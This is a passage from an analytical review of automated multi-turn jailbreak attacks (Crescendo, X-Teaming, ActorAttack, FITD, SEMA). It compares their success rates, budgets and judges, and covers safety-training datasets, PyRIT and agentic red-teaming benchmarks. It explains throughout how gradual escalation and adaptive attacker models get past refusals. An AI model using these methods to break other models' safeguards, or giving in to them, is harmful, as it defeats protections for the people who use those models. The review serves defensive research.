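Li and colleagues also tested order with another method, multi-round conversational jailbreaking (MRCJ), in which the attacker asks a series of prepared questions before the final request. Each question is labelled with a level of maliciousness. They compared questions in order of rising maliciousness, repeated mild questions, and questions in random order. All three schedules had the same number of turns and led to the same 50 AdvBench requests.

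| Target | Rising order | Repeated mild questions | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li and colleagues conclude that rising order was the strongest on every model, but it tied for first on three of them. With 50 requests per test, it clearly beat both random order and repeated mild questions only on Llama-3. Against the two Vicuna models, repeated mild questions worked just as well, while random order did much worse. Random order can put a blatant question near the start, so rising order may help partly by avoiding an early refusal.

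They then varied the pace of escalation while keeping the number of steps and the final level the same. An even climb worked best on average, with a final success rate of 90%. But on Llama-3 it reached only 68%, compared with 96% for a schedule that escalated little until a large jump at the end. On Qwen2, the even climb succeeded 100% of the time and the late jump only 28%. A tester who relies on one script could badly underestimate the risk for some models.

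These figures also vary between experiments. The even climb appears to be the same schedule as the rising order in the table, but its success rate was 22 points higher on ChatGLM and 14 points lower on Llama-3. The late jump's effects on Llama-3 and Qwen2 are larger than those differences, but many of the smaller gaps between schedules could be noise. All seven targets are older open models.

### Which turns a successful attack needs

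If order matters, some turns must contribute more than others to a successful attack. *Not All Turns Matter* tested this by removing one earlier turn, both the attacker's message and the reply, from a successful conversation and having the target answer the attacker's last message again. Removing the turn made the final reply safe in 47.1% of cases. The other 52.9% of turns were redundant by this test.

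Removing a turn from a failed conversation changed the result only 5.9% of the time, so most failures didn't depend on a single bad turn.

The share of necessary turns in successful attacks may be too high, because the target samples a new reply each time and might have refused on a second try even with the whole conversation in place. Repeating the final request with the full conversation intact would measure how often that happens. The test can also miss turns that duplicate each other. If the cooking assistant has named the same two ingredients in two answers, removing either answer makes no difference, but removing both might.

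*Not All Turns Matter* uses the same procedure in TRACE, its training method. The credit for turn $t$ is the drop in the evaluator's score when that turn is missing:

$$c_t = E(r_T, x) - E(r'_T, x)$$

Here $r_T$ is the original final reply, $r'_T$ is the new one and $x$ is the goal. TRACE standardises the credits within a conversation to get $z_t$, then turns them into weights for the earlier turns:

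$$m_t = (1-\lambda) + \lambda\,(T-1)\,\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s<T} e^{z_s}}$$

The setting $\lambda$ determines how far the weights can depart from equal credit, and the last turn always has a weight of 1. Suppose three earlier turns have shares of 60%, 30% and 10% in the fraction, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Their weights are 1.4, 0.95 and 0.65, which still average 1, so training reinforces the first turn most. This weighting, combined with penalties for unhelpful turns in failed conversations, achieved a success rate about 25% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest competing reinforcement learning method.

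Successful conversations usually began with messages that a safety classifier rated as safe and became more harmful later, while failed ones were often too direct at the start or stayed harmless until the end. This fits the case for gradual escalation, but the correlation doesn't show that escalation caused the successes, because a target that cooperates also gives the attacker more opportunity to escalate.

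Attackers could still succeed against Qwen2.5-7B after a refusal in the first two turns, but they rarely did against gpt-oss-20b. A prewritten script that provokes an early refusal is therefore a greater handicap against gpt-oss-20b.

### Five attacks on equal budgets

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between Crescendo and the planners. They ran Crescendo, ActorAttack, X-Teaming, FITD and Chain of Attack on the 159 standard HarmBench goals, with Qwen-2.5-32B as the attacker model for all five. Every conversation had at most five turns.

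Their larger budget followed each method's original design, capped at 50 calls to the target. ActorAttack could try five actors, X-Teaming could try ten plans, and Crescendo could retry each turn ten times. The smaller budget allowed ten calls, one plan and no restarts. The table gives each attack's success rate with the larger budget and then the smaller one, as scored by that attack's own judge.

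| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% → 79.3% | 24.1% → 24.8% | 72.3% → 73.0% | 61.0% → 57.9% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% → 71.7% | 56.6% → 31.8% | 89.9% → 69.2% | 76.6% → 45.3% |
| ActorAttack | 64.8% → 30.8% | 35.2% → 15.1% | 59.8% → 23.9% | 52.2% → 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% → 80.5% | 81.1% → 45.9% | 97.5% → 84.3% | 83.7% → 62.9% |
| FITD | 86.8% → 79.3% | 71.1% → 65.4% | 92.5% → 92.5% | 93.1% → 88.7% |

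ActorAttack lost more than half of its successes on every target, and X-Teaming's success rate fell by 16 to 31 points. Crescendo's success rate hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that success rates partly measure how much searching an attacker is allowed to do.

Crescendo might still benefit from a larger search, despite its stability. Its larger budget allowed only more attempts at refused turns, never a second conversation. X-Teaming went from ten possible conversations to one, so the reduction could hurt its performance much more. Those ten conversations also used different plans, and this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of varied plans from the benefit of ten attempts.

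### What the judges changed

The last table can't be used to rank the attacks, because different judges scored them. Chain of Attack and FITD each have a yes-or-no judge, and the other three attacks share a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescored the replies and counted a success only when all three judges agreed.

With the larger budget against GPT-4o, Crescendo fell from 74.2% to 64.8% and ActorAttack from 64.8% to 43.4%. Chain of Attack fell much further, from 92.5% to 49.1%, and FITD, which had started ahead of Crescendo, finished last at 17.6%. When FITD's replies from the smaller-budget runs were rescored with one judge at a time, Chain of Attack's judge accepted fewer than half as many as FITD's own judge. The judge that an attack's developers chose may suit that attack's typical replies too well.

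All three judges were GPT-4o with different instructions, so their disagreements came from the wording of those instructions. Agreement among them is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges, because GPT-4o could make the same mistake under all three sets of instructions.

Requiring the judges to agree also disadvantages attacks that use a lenient judge. FITD stops when its own judge marks a reply as successful, even if a stricter judge would reject it. With the stricter judge, FITD might have continued and obtained a better answer. Crescendo and X-Teaming already used the strictest of the three judges during the conversation. Some of FITD's drop may therefore come from stopping too early rather than from an inability to reach the goal.

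This table combines the smaller budget with the agreement of all three judges:

| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Chain of Attack | ActorAttack | FITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 19.5% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.2% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.5% | 59.1% | 40.3% | 17.6% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.9% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 18.9% | 22.6% |

Crescendo led on three targets and X-Teaming led on GPT-5. The gap on each target was seven to 12 goals out of 159, which could be chance. Averaged over the four targets, Crescendo reached 49% and X-Teaming 46%. Making a separate plan for each goal therefore gave X-Teaming no measurable advantage when it could try only one plan per goal.

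The ten-call limit also affects the two attacks differently. Crescendo retries only the lowest-scoring replies, but this version of X-Teaming retries any reply that doesn't beat its best score, up to three times per turn. Two stalled turns can therefore use eight of its ten calls.

Another of their experiments allowed 20 calls, still without restarts, and used the five-point judge. With ten calls, Crescendo had led by the same judge on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. With 20, X-Teaming led by 81.8% to 78.6% on GPT-4o and by 74.2% to 68.6% on Llama-3-70B. These differences are also small, but they show that even a call limit that is the same for both attacks can change the ranking if it suits the way one of them uses its calls.

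### Swapping parts between attacks

Zhang and colleagues then tried to find which parts produced the differences. They started with Crescendo and replaced its message generator with those of the other four attacks. They kept the best generator and did the same with the rewriting method, then with the rules for retrying and moving on. The target was GPT-4o, with five turns and 20 calls.

Crescendo's generator performed best, and replacing it substantially reduced success. Changing the rewriting method or the retry rules made less difference. The paper concludes that how an attacker generates messages accounts for most of the variation in success.

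However, message generation here includes strategy as well as wording. The instructions for Crescendo's generator contain its escalation strategy and worked examples, while those for X-Teaming's contain the plan for the goal, so replacing one generator with the other changes both the strategy and how the attacker writes messages. To make the parts compatible, the researchers also limited ActorAttack to one actor and X-Teaming to its first plan. The swaps therefore compare single routes to the goal and don't measure the benefit of having alternatives.

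Starting from Crescendo may have favoured its generator too, because the other generators first had to work with Crescendo's rewriting and retry rules. Five options for each of three parts give 125 possible combinations. Testing one part at a time covers at most 13 of them, so it could miss a good combination whose parts each do badly alone.

The researchers used the results to build CrescendoX, which combines Crescendo's message generator with X-Teaming's rewriting and retry rules. They compared it with both source attacks on 21 targets, again with at most 20 calls and no restarts:

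| Target | CrescendoX | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 78.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 | 38.7% | 25.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.1% | 49.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 65.4% | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5% | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| Average of all 21 | 71.0% | 55.5% | 50.7% |

CrescendoX beat both source attacks on 19 targets. Crescendo did better on the two Claude models, by ten goals on one and five on the other, but these differences could be due to chance.

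The comparison between CrescendoX and X-Teaming is the clearest test of a generated plan against a fixed strategy. Both attackers used the same rewriting method, retry rules and budget, and differed only in the message generator. CrescendoX, which uses Crescendo's fixed strategy, was ahead on all 21 targets, by about 20 points on average.

That result might look different with a better planner. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o to write X-Teaming's plans, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the smaller Qwen-2.5-32B to generate prompts. Mastermind's results showed how much a weak planner can reduce an attack's success. X-Teaming also had only five turns to carry out its plan here, instead of its usual seven. Crescendo needs no planner, and its instructions contain human-written examples.

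The wider test also complicates the finding that rewriting and retry rules matter only moderately. Adding X-Teaming's rules to Crescendo raised its success rate by 5.7 points on GPT-4o, the only target in the swap experiment. Across all 21 targets, the average gain was nearly 16 points, and on Qwen 3.5 Flash the gain was 37. Some of this gain may have come from using more of the budget. Crescendo can finish in five calls if the target never gives a flat refusal, while CrescendoX keeps retrying until its score improves or its retries run out.

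The same judge guided these attacks and decided whether they succeeded, so all three sets of success rates may be too high. The comparison between them is more reliable than the rates themselves because the same judge was used for all three.

### One strategy many times or many plans once

X-Teaming's main advantage should appear when it can try several plans. Zhang and colleagues tested this over 15 runs, dropping each goal once an attacker had achieved it. X-Teaming used a different plan in every run. The other attacker used Crescendo's strategy each time but sampled its messages with more randomness so that the conversations varied. Both used X-Teaming's rewriting method and retry rules.

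The attacker using Crescendo's strategy met most of its goals within the first few runs. X-Teaming improved more slowly but eventually reached a similar success rate, so a list of plans was not needed for a high rate over many runs. This is consistent with the earlier estimate that extra attempts alone could explain X-Teaming's gains from more plans.

The researchers also compared the messages sent in different runs at the same goal. They used a language model to score how similar the messages were in meaning, with higher scores for greater similarity:

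| Target | Part of the conversation | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | First message | 0.784 | 0.756 |
| Llama-3-70B | Average over all turns | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| GPT-4o | First message | 0.811 | 0.772 |
| GPT-4o | Average over all turns | 0.815 | 0.809 |

X-Teaming's opening questions were more varied, but its conversations as a whole were barely more varied. In the sauce example, a catering student and a food writer might start with different questions, then both ask how much of each ingredient the sauce needs.

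A planning attacker and a fixed script may find different weaknesses even when their success rates are similar. One might meet goals that the other misses, or reveal that the target trusts customers who claim a profession, and counting the goals met in each run wouldn't show either. A developer who wants to train against a range of attacks may therefore have reason to use varied plans, even if one repeated strategy succeeds as often.

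### Writing messages without seeing the replies

The two best attacks in the equal-budget test, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both write their messages during the conversation. The other three prepare a sequence first, although they can revise it after a failure. This fits the idea that reacting to replies helps, but the five attacks differ in many other ways. ActorAttack's own test isolated the effect of revision better by comparing the same attacker with and without it. Revision added 8.5 points on average.

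*SEMA* reports that its attacker can do very well even though it writes all its messages in advance, without seeing any replies. Its developers first trained it not to refuse, then trained it with reinforcement learning on simulated conversations with a target.

These are its success rates on HarmBench in a single attempt. None of the goals came from the benchmark that supplied its training data.

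| Attack | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 79.8% | 70.6% | 74.5% | 39.0% |
| Crescendo | 47.8% | 34.0% | 40.9% | 35.2% |
| X-Teaming | 44.7% | 22.0% | 45.3% | 18.9% |
| GOAT | 29.6% | 4.4% | 22.6% | 3.8% |
| ActorAttack | 11.5% | 9.6% | 7.7% | 14.1% |

For this table, the researchers let Crescendo, GOAT and ActorAttack converse with GPT-4.1-mini, then used the resulting messages against the other targets. X-Teaming conversed with GPT-4o, which isn't in the table. The table therefore compares prewritten messages with adaptive ones only in the GPT-4.1-mini column, where the first three attackers faced the model they had adapted to.

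SEMA still led Crescendo there by 32 points, but only SEMA had special training, which seems to explain much of the difference. When the researchers instead trained two versions of their attacker on fixed sets of examples, these succeeded on only 25.2% and 23.9% of goals against GPT-4.1-mini, well below Crescendo. A prewritten sequence can therefore be very effective without feedback during the attack if the attacker has already learned from replies in many simulated conversations.

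SEMA's success also came partly from having several turns. In a separate test with a small attacker model, the researchers varied the maximum number of turns during training from one to ten. Success was highest at seven and fell at ten, perhaps because the small model couldn't write good ten-turn sequences. SEMA can't react to the target's replies, so any gain from extra turns has to come from the messages themselves and from what the target has already written. But total message length followed the same pattern, so the test doesn't separate the effect of more turns from the effect of more text.

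A fair test of adaptation would train two attackers in the same way but let only one read the target's replies. *SEMA* suggests future work on attackers that react to replies and need few turns.

### Fixed, adaptive and agent-based control

Li and colleagues compared three levels of decision-making in modified versions of X-Teaming. They tested each version on 100 JailbreakBench goals, with seven turns and the same number of retries. The fixed version followed one plan from start to finish. The adaptive version selected from a pool of plans based on the verifier's scores, using an epsilon-greedy rule like RedTWIZ's. In the agent-based version, a language model read the full history and made the choice.

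| Target | Fixed | Adaptive | Agent-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |
| Average | 51% | 60% | 74% |

On all four targets, the adaptive version succeeded more often than the fixed one, and the agent-based version succeeded more often than either. The adaptive version's lead could be chance on any single target, but its lead on all four makes a real gain more likely. The agent-based version's lead over the fixed one is far too large to be chance.

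The fixed version in this experiment followed a single X-Teaming plan without revising it, so unlike Crescendo, it couldn't change course after each reply. The result can therefore be consistent with the finding that X-Teaming was no better than Crescendo on an equal budget. The agent-based version added both alternative plans and a model that could reason about the conversation. The experiment is good evidence that the two together beat a rigid plan, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

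The agent-based and adaptive versions may also have had more chances to succeed. When a method produces several candidate replies, Li and colleagues count the goal as met if any of them reaches the threshold. They kept the number of turns and retries constant but don't report the total number of calls. If the plan pool led to more conversations per goal, some of the gain came from repeated attempts.

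Testing an agent-based version limited to one plan would show how much reasoning about the target's replies adds on its own. Adding Crescendo to the same test would show whether that reasoning works without a plan.

### The same attacks in a different order

The gap between the attacks can also change with the benchmark. *Not All Turns Matter* ran Crescendo and ActorAttack against Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of goals, with the same classifier as judge. Crescendo led by 30 points on HarmBench and 20 on another benchmark, but by only six on JailbreakBench. Zhang and colleagues used only HarmBench, so the size of Crescendo's lead in their tests may not hold for other goals.

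Two studies disagree even when the goals come from the same benchmark. Both tested gpt-oss-20b on HarmBench and used HarmBench's classifier as the judge:

| Study | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| *SEMA* | 35.2% | 14.1% |
| *Not All Turns Matter* | 10.7% | 40.9% |

The gaps are too large to be due to chance, so the two studies must have run the attacks differently. One known difference is that *SEMA* took its Crescendo messages from conversations with GPT-4.1-mini. These borrowed messages may have worked better than messages written for the target, though that would be surprising. Attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely recover from an early refusal, and its cautious replies may lead a live attacker towards harmless questions. A conversation developed with a more cooperative model would avoid being led that way.

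If this explanation is right, adapting to a very cautious target can sometimes make an attack less effective. One way to test this would be to run Crescendo against gpt-oss-20b both live and with borrowed messages, using the same attacker model and budget.

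## Uses in safety training and in testing deployed systems

When the cooking assistant gives away the recipe, its developer can see from the conversation where it should have stopped. The developer can train the model on a corrected copy of the conversation, or rerun the attacker after each change to see whether the weakness remains.

### From attacks to training examples

Ren and colleagues used ActorAttack to build a training set called SafeMTData. They took 600 harmful instructions from the circuit-breaker training data, filtered to remove overlap with HarmBench, and turned them into 1,680 conversations. They then used a judge to find the first harmful reply in each conversation and replaced that reply with a refusal.

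Rahman and colleagues did the same on a larger scale with X-Teaming. They sampled 10,000 harmful requests in 13 risk categories and ran two to five plans for each against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The resulting dataset, XGuard-Train, has 30,695 conversations with an average of 5.1 turns. Where an attack had succeeded, they had a language model replace the harmful reply with a refusal, instructing it to explain why the request was unsafe and to fit the refusal into the conversation.

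In the sauce example, the model would train on the catering student's harmless questions, the assistant's ordinary answers, and then a refusal to give the quantities. The refusal may come later in XGuard-Train than in SafeMTData, because X-Teaming continues until a reply scores 5 and the published instructions replace only the reply to the last message. In an XGuard-Train conversation, the assistant could therefore still reveal two secret ingredients before refusing the rest.

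Ren and colleagues tested SafeMTData on Llama-3-8B, where ActorAttack had succeeded on 78.0% of goals:

| Training | ActorAttack's success rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 78.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on SafeMTData | 32.0% |
| Circuit breakers, single-turn data | 28.0% |
| Circuit breakers, SafeMTData | 16.5% |

Circuit-breaker training worked better with dialogues than with single prompts. Fine-tuning on the same dialogues left about twice as many successful attacks as circuit-breaker training did. But ActorAttack generated both the training dialogues and the test attacks, so these results don't show how well the trained models would resist a different attacker.

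### Training against one attacker

Rahman and colleagues ran that test by training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on ordinary instruction data, either alone or mixed with one of the two safety datasets, and then attacking each version with both X-Teaming and ActorAttack.

Their paper gives two different success rates for X-Teaming against the Llama model trained on XGuard-Train, 52.2% in a table and 22.6% in the text. The table's figure comes from the larger configuration, with 50 plans and ten turns. The text doesn't state a configuration, but it compares 22.6% with a baseline of 80.5%, which the table doesn't mark as coming from the larger configuration. Both rates correspond to whole numbers of goals out of 159 (83 and 36), so they look like results from two separate tests. The 22.6% figure most likely comes from the default configuration, and the table below assumes this.

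| Model and added safety data | X-Teaming, default (probable) | X-Teaming, larger | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 80.5% | Not reported | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SafeMTData | 49.1% | 93.7% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 52.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, none | 79.2% | Not reported | 21.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SafeMTData | 77.4% | Not reported | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, XGuard-Train | 40.9% | Not reported | 18.2% |

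The 80.5% baseline and the 93.7% for SafeMTData in the original table aren't comparable, because the attacker probably had a much larger budget in the second test. The table therefore doesn't show that the training helped X-Teaming, although it appears to.

On both models, each dataset protected best against the attacker that had produced it. SafeMTData barely changed X-Teaming's success rate against Qwen, and the earlier tests on Llama-3-8B showed no protection either. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, where the rate fell from 80.5% to 49.1%, but this result depends on the assumption about configurations.

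Rahman and colleagues suggest that SafeMTData is over-optimised for ActorAttack. XGuard-Train may have a milder form of the same problem. Training on it cut ActorAttack's success rate sharply on Llama, but on Qwen the rate fell only from 21.4% to 18.2%, a difference of five goals that could be due to chance.

One argument for XGuard-Train over SafeMTData is that models trained on it have a lower average attack success rate across the two attacks. That average includes the attack each dataset came from, so it is weak evidence of how the models would handle new attackers. Testing both sets of models against Crescendo or GOAT would have been more informative. The XGuard-Train models also trained on about 14,000 safety conversations, roughly eight times as many as SafeMTData contains, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data.

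Training on XGuard-Train, a dataset of X-Teaming's own attacks, also didn't stop a persistent attacker. In its larger configuration, X-Teaming still met more than half of its goals against the Llama model trained on that data.

The training also had side effects. Qwen's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 70% to 33% after training on SafeMTData and to 63% after training on XGuard-Train. On one collection of single-turn jailbreaks, the harmfulness rate was 18% for the Llama model trained on XGuard-Train and 10% for the other two Llama models. Rahman and colleagues tested general ability with separate questions, which wouldn't show whether a model had become too suspicious in long conversations. For example, a cooking assistant trained this way might refuse to help a real catering student.

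### Tools for routine testing

PyRIT, the Microsoft toolkit that other researchers used to run Crescendo, offers several of these attackers through one interface. According to Microsoft's documentation page *Multi-Turn Attacks*, the tester chooses a target, an attacker model and a scorer. The simplest attack repeats a loop of message, reply and score. PyRIT also includes Crescendo, with a separate limit on backtracks, and TAP's tree search.

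Other attacks in PyRIT don't need an attacker model. One sends a prewritten series of messages, and another splits a request into parts. So a tester can compare an adaptive attacker with a fixed script on the same system.

The documentation shows sample runs from June 2026. The simplest attack failed within its two-turn limit, while Crescendo succeeded with a limit of two turns and one backtrack. Microsoft kept these limits small so that the runs would finish quickly, and each attack was run once, with a different goal. The results therefore show how the software works but don't measure how well the target resists attack. In the first example, the target also grades its own replies, which a real test should avoid.

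*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a 2025 account from Microsoft, describes how the company used PyRIT to move from fully manual testing to red-teaming supported by automation. Automated runs are easy to repeat, so testers can check whether a failure can happen and estimate how often it does.

A tester can change the turn limit, the number of backtracks and runs, the attacker model and the scorer. A developer who publishes an attack success rate in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, needs to include these settings too. Without them, a low rate could mean either that the model is resistant or that the attacker was allowed few turns, backtracks or runs.

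Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* lists Crescendo, GOAT and PAIR alongside scripted attacks. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which tests a deployed agent through dialogue alone. Hosted services charge for calls and limit their rate, so the tool escalates in steps and has rules for when to stop.

AI-Infra-Guard also checks for leaks with canary tokens, unique strings that should never appear in a reply. For example, a restaurant could add an invented ingredient to the test copy of its recipe. If that ingredient's name appears in a reply, the assistant has leaked the recipe, and no judge is needed to confirm it. The check would also avoid counting a recipe the assistant made up as a successful attack. But it would miss a reply that revealed every real ingredient and left out the invented one.

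### Targets that make decisions and take actions

An agent can do harm without writing forbidden text, for example by approving a false expense claim. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examines how well PyRIT supports tests for such threats, including tool misuse and corruption of an agent's stored memory. Results from chat tests may not carry over to agents, since simulated tools made Crescendo and X-Teaming less successful in AJAR's tests.

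*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 such scenarios. In one, a coding assistant has another user's password in its context. In another, an assistant decides whether to accept a conference paper based on reviewers' scores. The attacker controls one part of the input, such as the reply to the reviewers, and a program checks the target's output for the forbidden decision or text.

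In the main tests, the targets had no working tools. They recorded their decisions and actions in structured output, but no actions were executed. The benchmark therefore measures whether an attacker can get a model to choose an action, but not what would happen if the action were executed on a real system.

Each run has up to 15 rounds. The target starts a new session in every round, but the attacker keeps all its earlier messages, the replies and the scorer's feedback. This resembles PAIR more than Crescendo, because the attacker can learn from failures but can't continue a conversation in which the target has already partly complied.

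Jain and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and targets. Each pair of models played every scenario five times, which made 945 runs. The table gives the share of runs that had succeeded by each round:

| Round | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
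| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one message would have found almost nothing. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so a longer limit would probably have produced more successes. Jain and colleagues' abstract, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, gives success rates of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, while the full paper gives 7.9% to 16.8%. Both describe 945 runs with the same models, so a change in the scoring probably explains the difference.

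### What the attacker learns between rounds

Fifteen rounds also give the attacker 15 chances, so it could succeed through repetition rather than learning. To separate the two, Jain and colleagues removed the attacker's history in three scenarios but kept the 15 attempts. The attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 runs with its history and in none without it. This is much stronger evidence for adaptation than most comparisons of chat attackers provide, though the history included the scorer's feedback as well as the target's replies. The gain also depended on the attacker model, since Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 11 of the 13 successes and GPT-5.4 for two.

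They then let the target remember earlier rounds and kept the attacker's instructions the same. The success rate fell from 57.4% (31 of 54 runs) to 31.5% (17 of 54). This fits the finding that R³ did worse when failed turns stayed in the target's history. However, 12 of the 14 lost successes came from one scenario, in which the target extracts tasks from meeting notes. Memory barely helped the coding assistant protect the password, and it made no overall difference to decisions about the conference paper.

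A developer who looked only at the low overall rates would also miss weaknesses specific to one model. In a larger repeat of two scenarios, attackers got the password from Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 runs and from Gemini in three. Gemini wrongly accepted the conference paper in 26 of 60 runs, while Claude never did.

A programmed check avoids a language model's lenient judgements but makes its own errors. When Jain and colleagues searched the whole output for protected text and made the other checks stricter, the number of successes rose from 108 to 152. Some of the extra cases were real leaks that the original check had missed, while others only repeated text the attacker had supplied. The wider search also reversed the order of the two most resistant models, placing GPT-5.4, with 34 successes against it, ahead of Claude, with 48.

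### Using the results to improve a system

Developers can fix some weaknesses without retraining the target. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the target's instructions, telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the main material. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. The paragraph stopped every attack in two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, but had no effect on leaks of the password. A similar instruction might stop the cooking assistant from believing a customer who claims the chef has changed the rules, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from revealing ingredients while describing the taste.

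The program around a model also affects how often attacks succeed. In an open competition, teams built attackers and defences around the same model, gpt-oss-20b, and attack success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the defences. Stronger defences weren't noticeably less helpful on harmless tasks, although the helpfulness tests used different scenarios and sometimes different versions of the defences.

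A developer may also want to save successful attacks and repeat them on the next version. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences word for word. The sequences worked again on the original target in 67.2% of trials, but on the other two models in only 11.8%. However, attacks developed against GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini 72.2% of the time. Stored attacks are useful for checking whether a known weakness remains, but resisting them is weak evidence that a different model is safe from an attacker that can adapt.

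Using several attacker models could widen the search, but the benchmark doesn't show that it is better than running one attacker for longer. The three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful messages as the best one alone, but they used three times as many runs. No successful message came from more than one attacker, so the combined total is the sum of their successes. The best attacker might have found more by itself if it had been given three times as many runs.

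### Whether to release the attackers

A program that helps developers find failures can also help others exploit them. Rahman and colleagues published their attacker, dataset and trained models, but require users to agree to terms that limit their use to research and defence. They argue that safety researchers lack multi-turn data and that motivated attackers would find the weaknesses anyway. Ren and colleagues also published their code, but shortened the harmful examples in their paper and promised to inform major developers before publication.

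*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* acknowledges that PyRIT can use an uncensored version of a model such as GPT-4 to jailbreak a target automatically. Microsoft released the toolkit openly so that other organisations could test their own systems.

Crescendo's history somewhat supports the argument that withholding code achieves little once the method is published. Its code was unavailable when researchers compared human and automated attackers in 2024, but other teams rebuilt it from the published description, and at least two toolkits now include it. Attackers might still have taken longer to find the method on their own.

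The need for a cooperative attacker model isn't much of a barrier either. PyRIT's documentation recommends a model without content moderation, but X-Teaming used an ordinary open model as its attacker, and terms of use don't deter people who are willing to break them.

Publishing the conversations carries a different risk from publishing the attacker agent. XGuard-Train replaces the harmful replies that completed an attack but keeps the messages that produced them. How useful those messages are to someone planning an attack depends on the attack method. In Jain and colleagues' replay test, few sequences worked on other models, whereas ActorAttack's prewritten questions worked for most goals against all five target models.

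The case for release also depends on how much defenders gain. The cross-test suggests that training on a fixed dataset protects a model mainly against the attacker that produced it. The attacker itself is probably more useful to a developer, because it can generate new conversations against each new version of a model. That ability is just as useful to someone who wants to misuse it.
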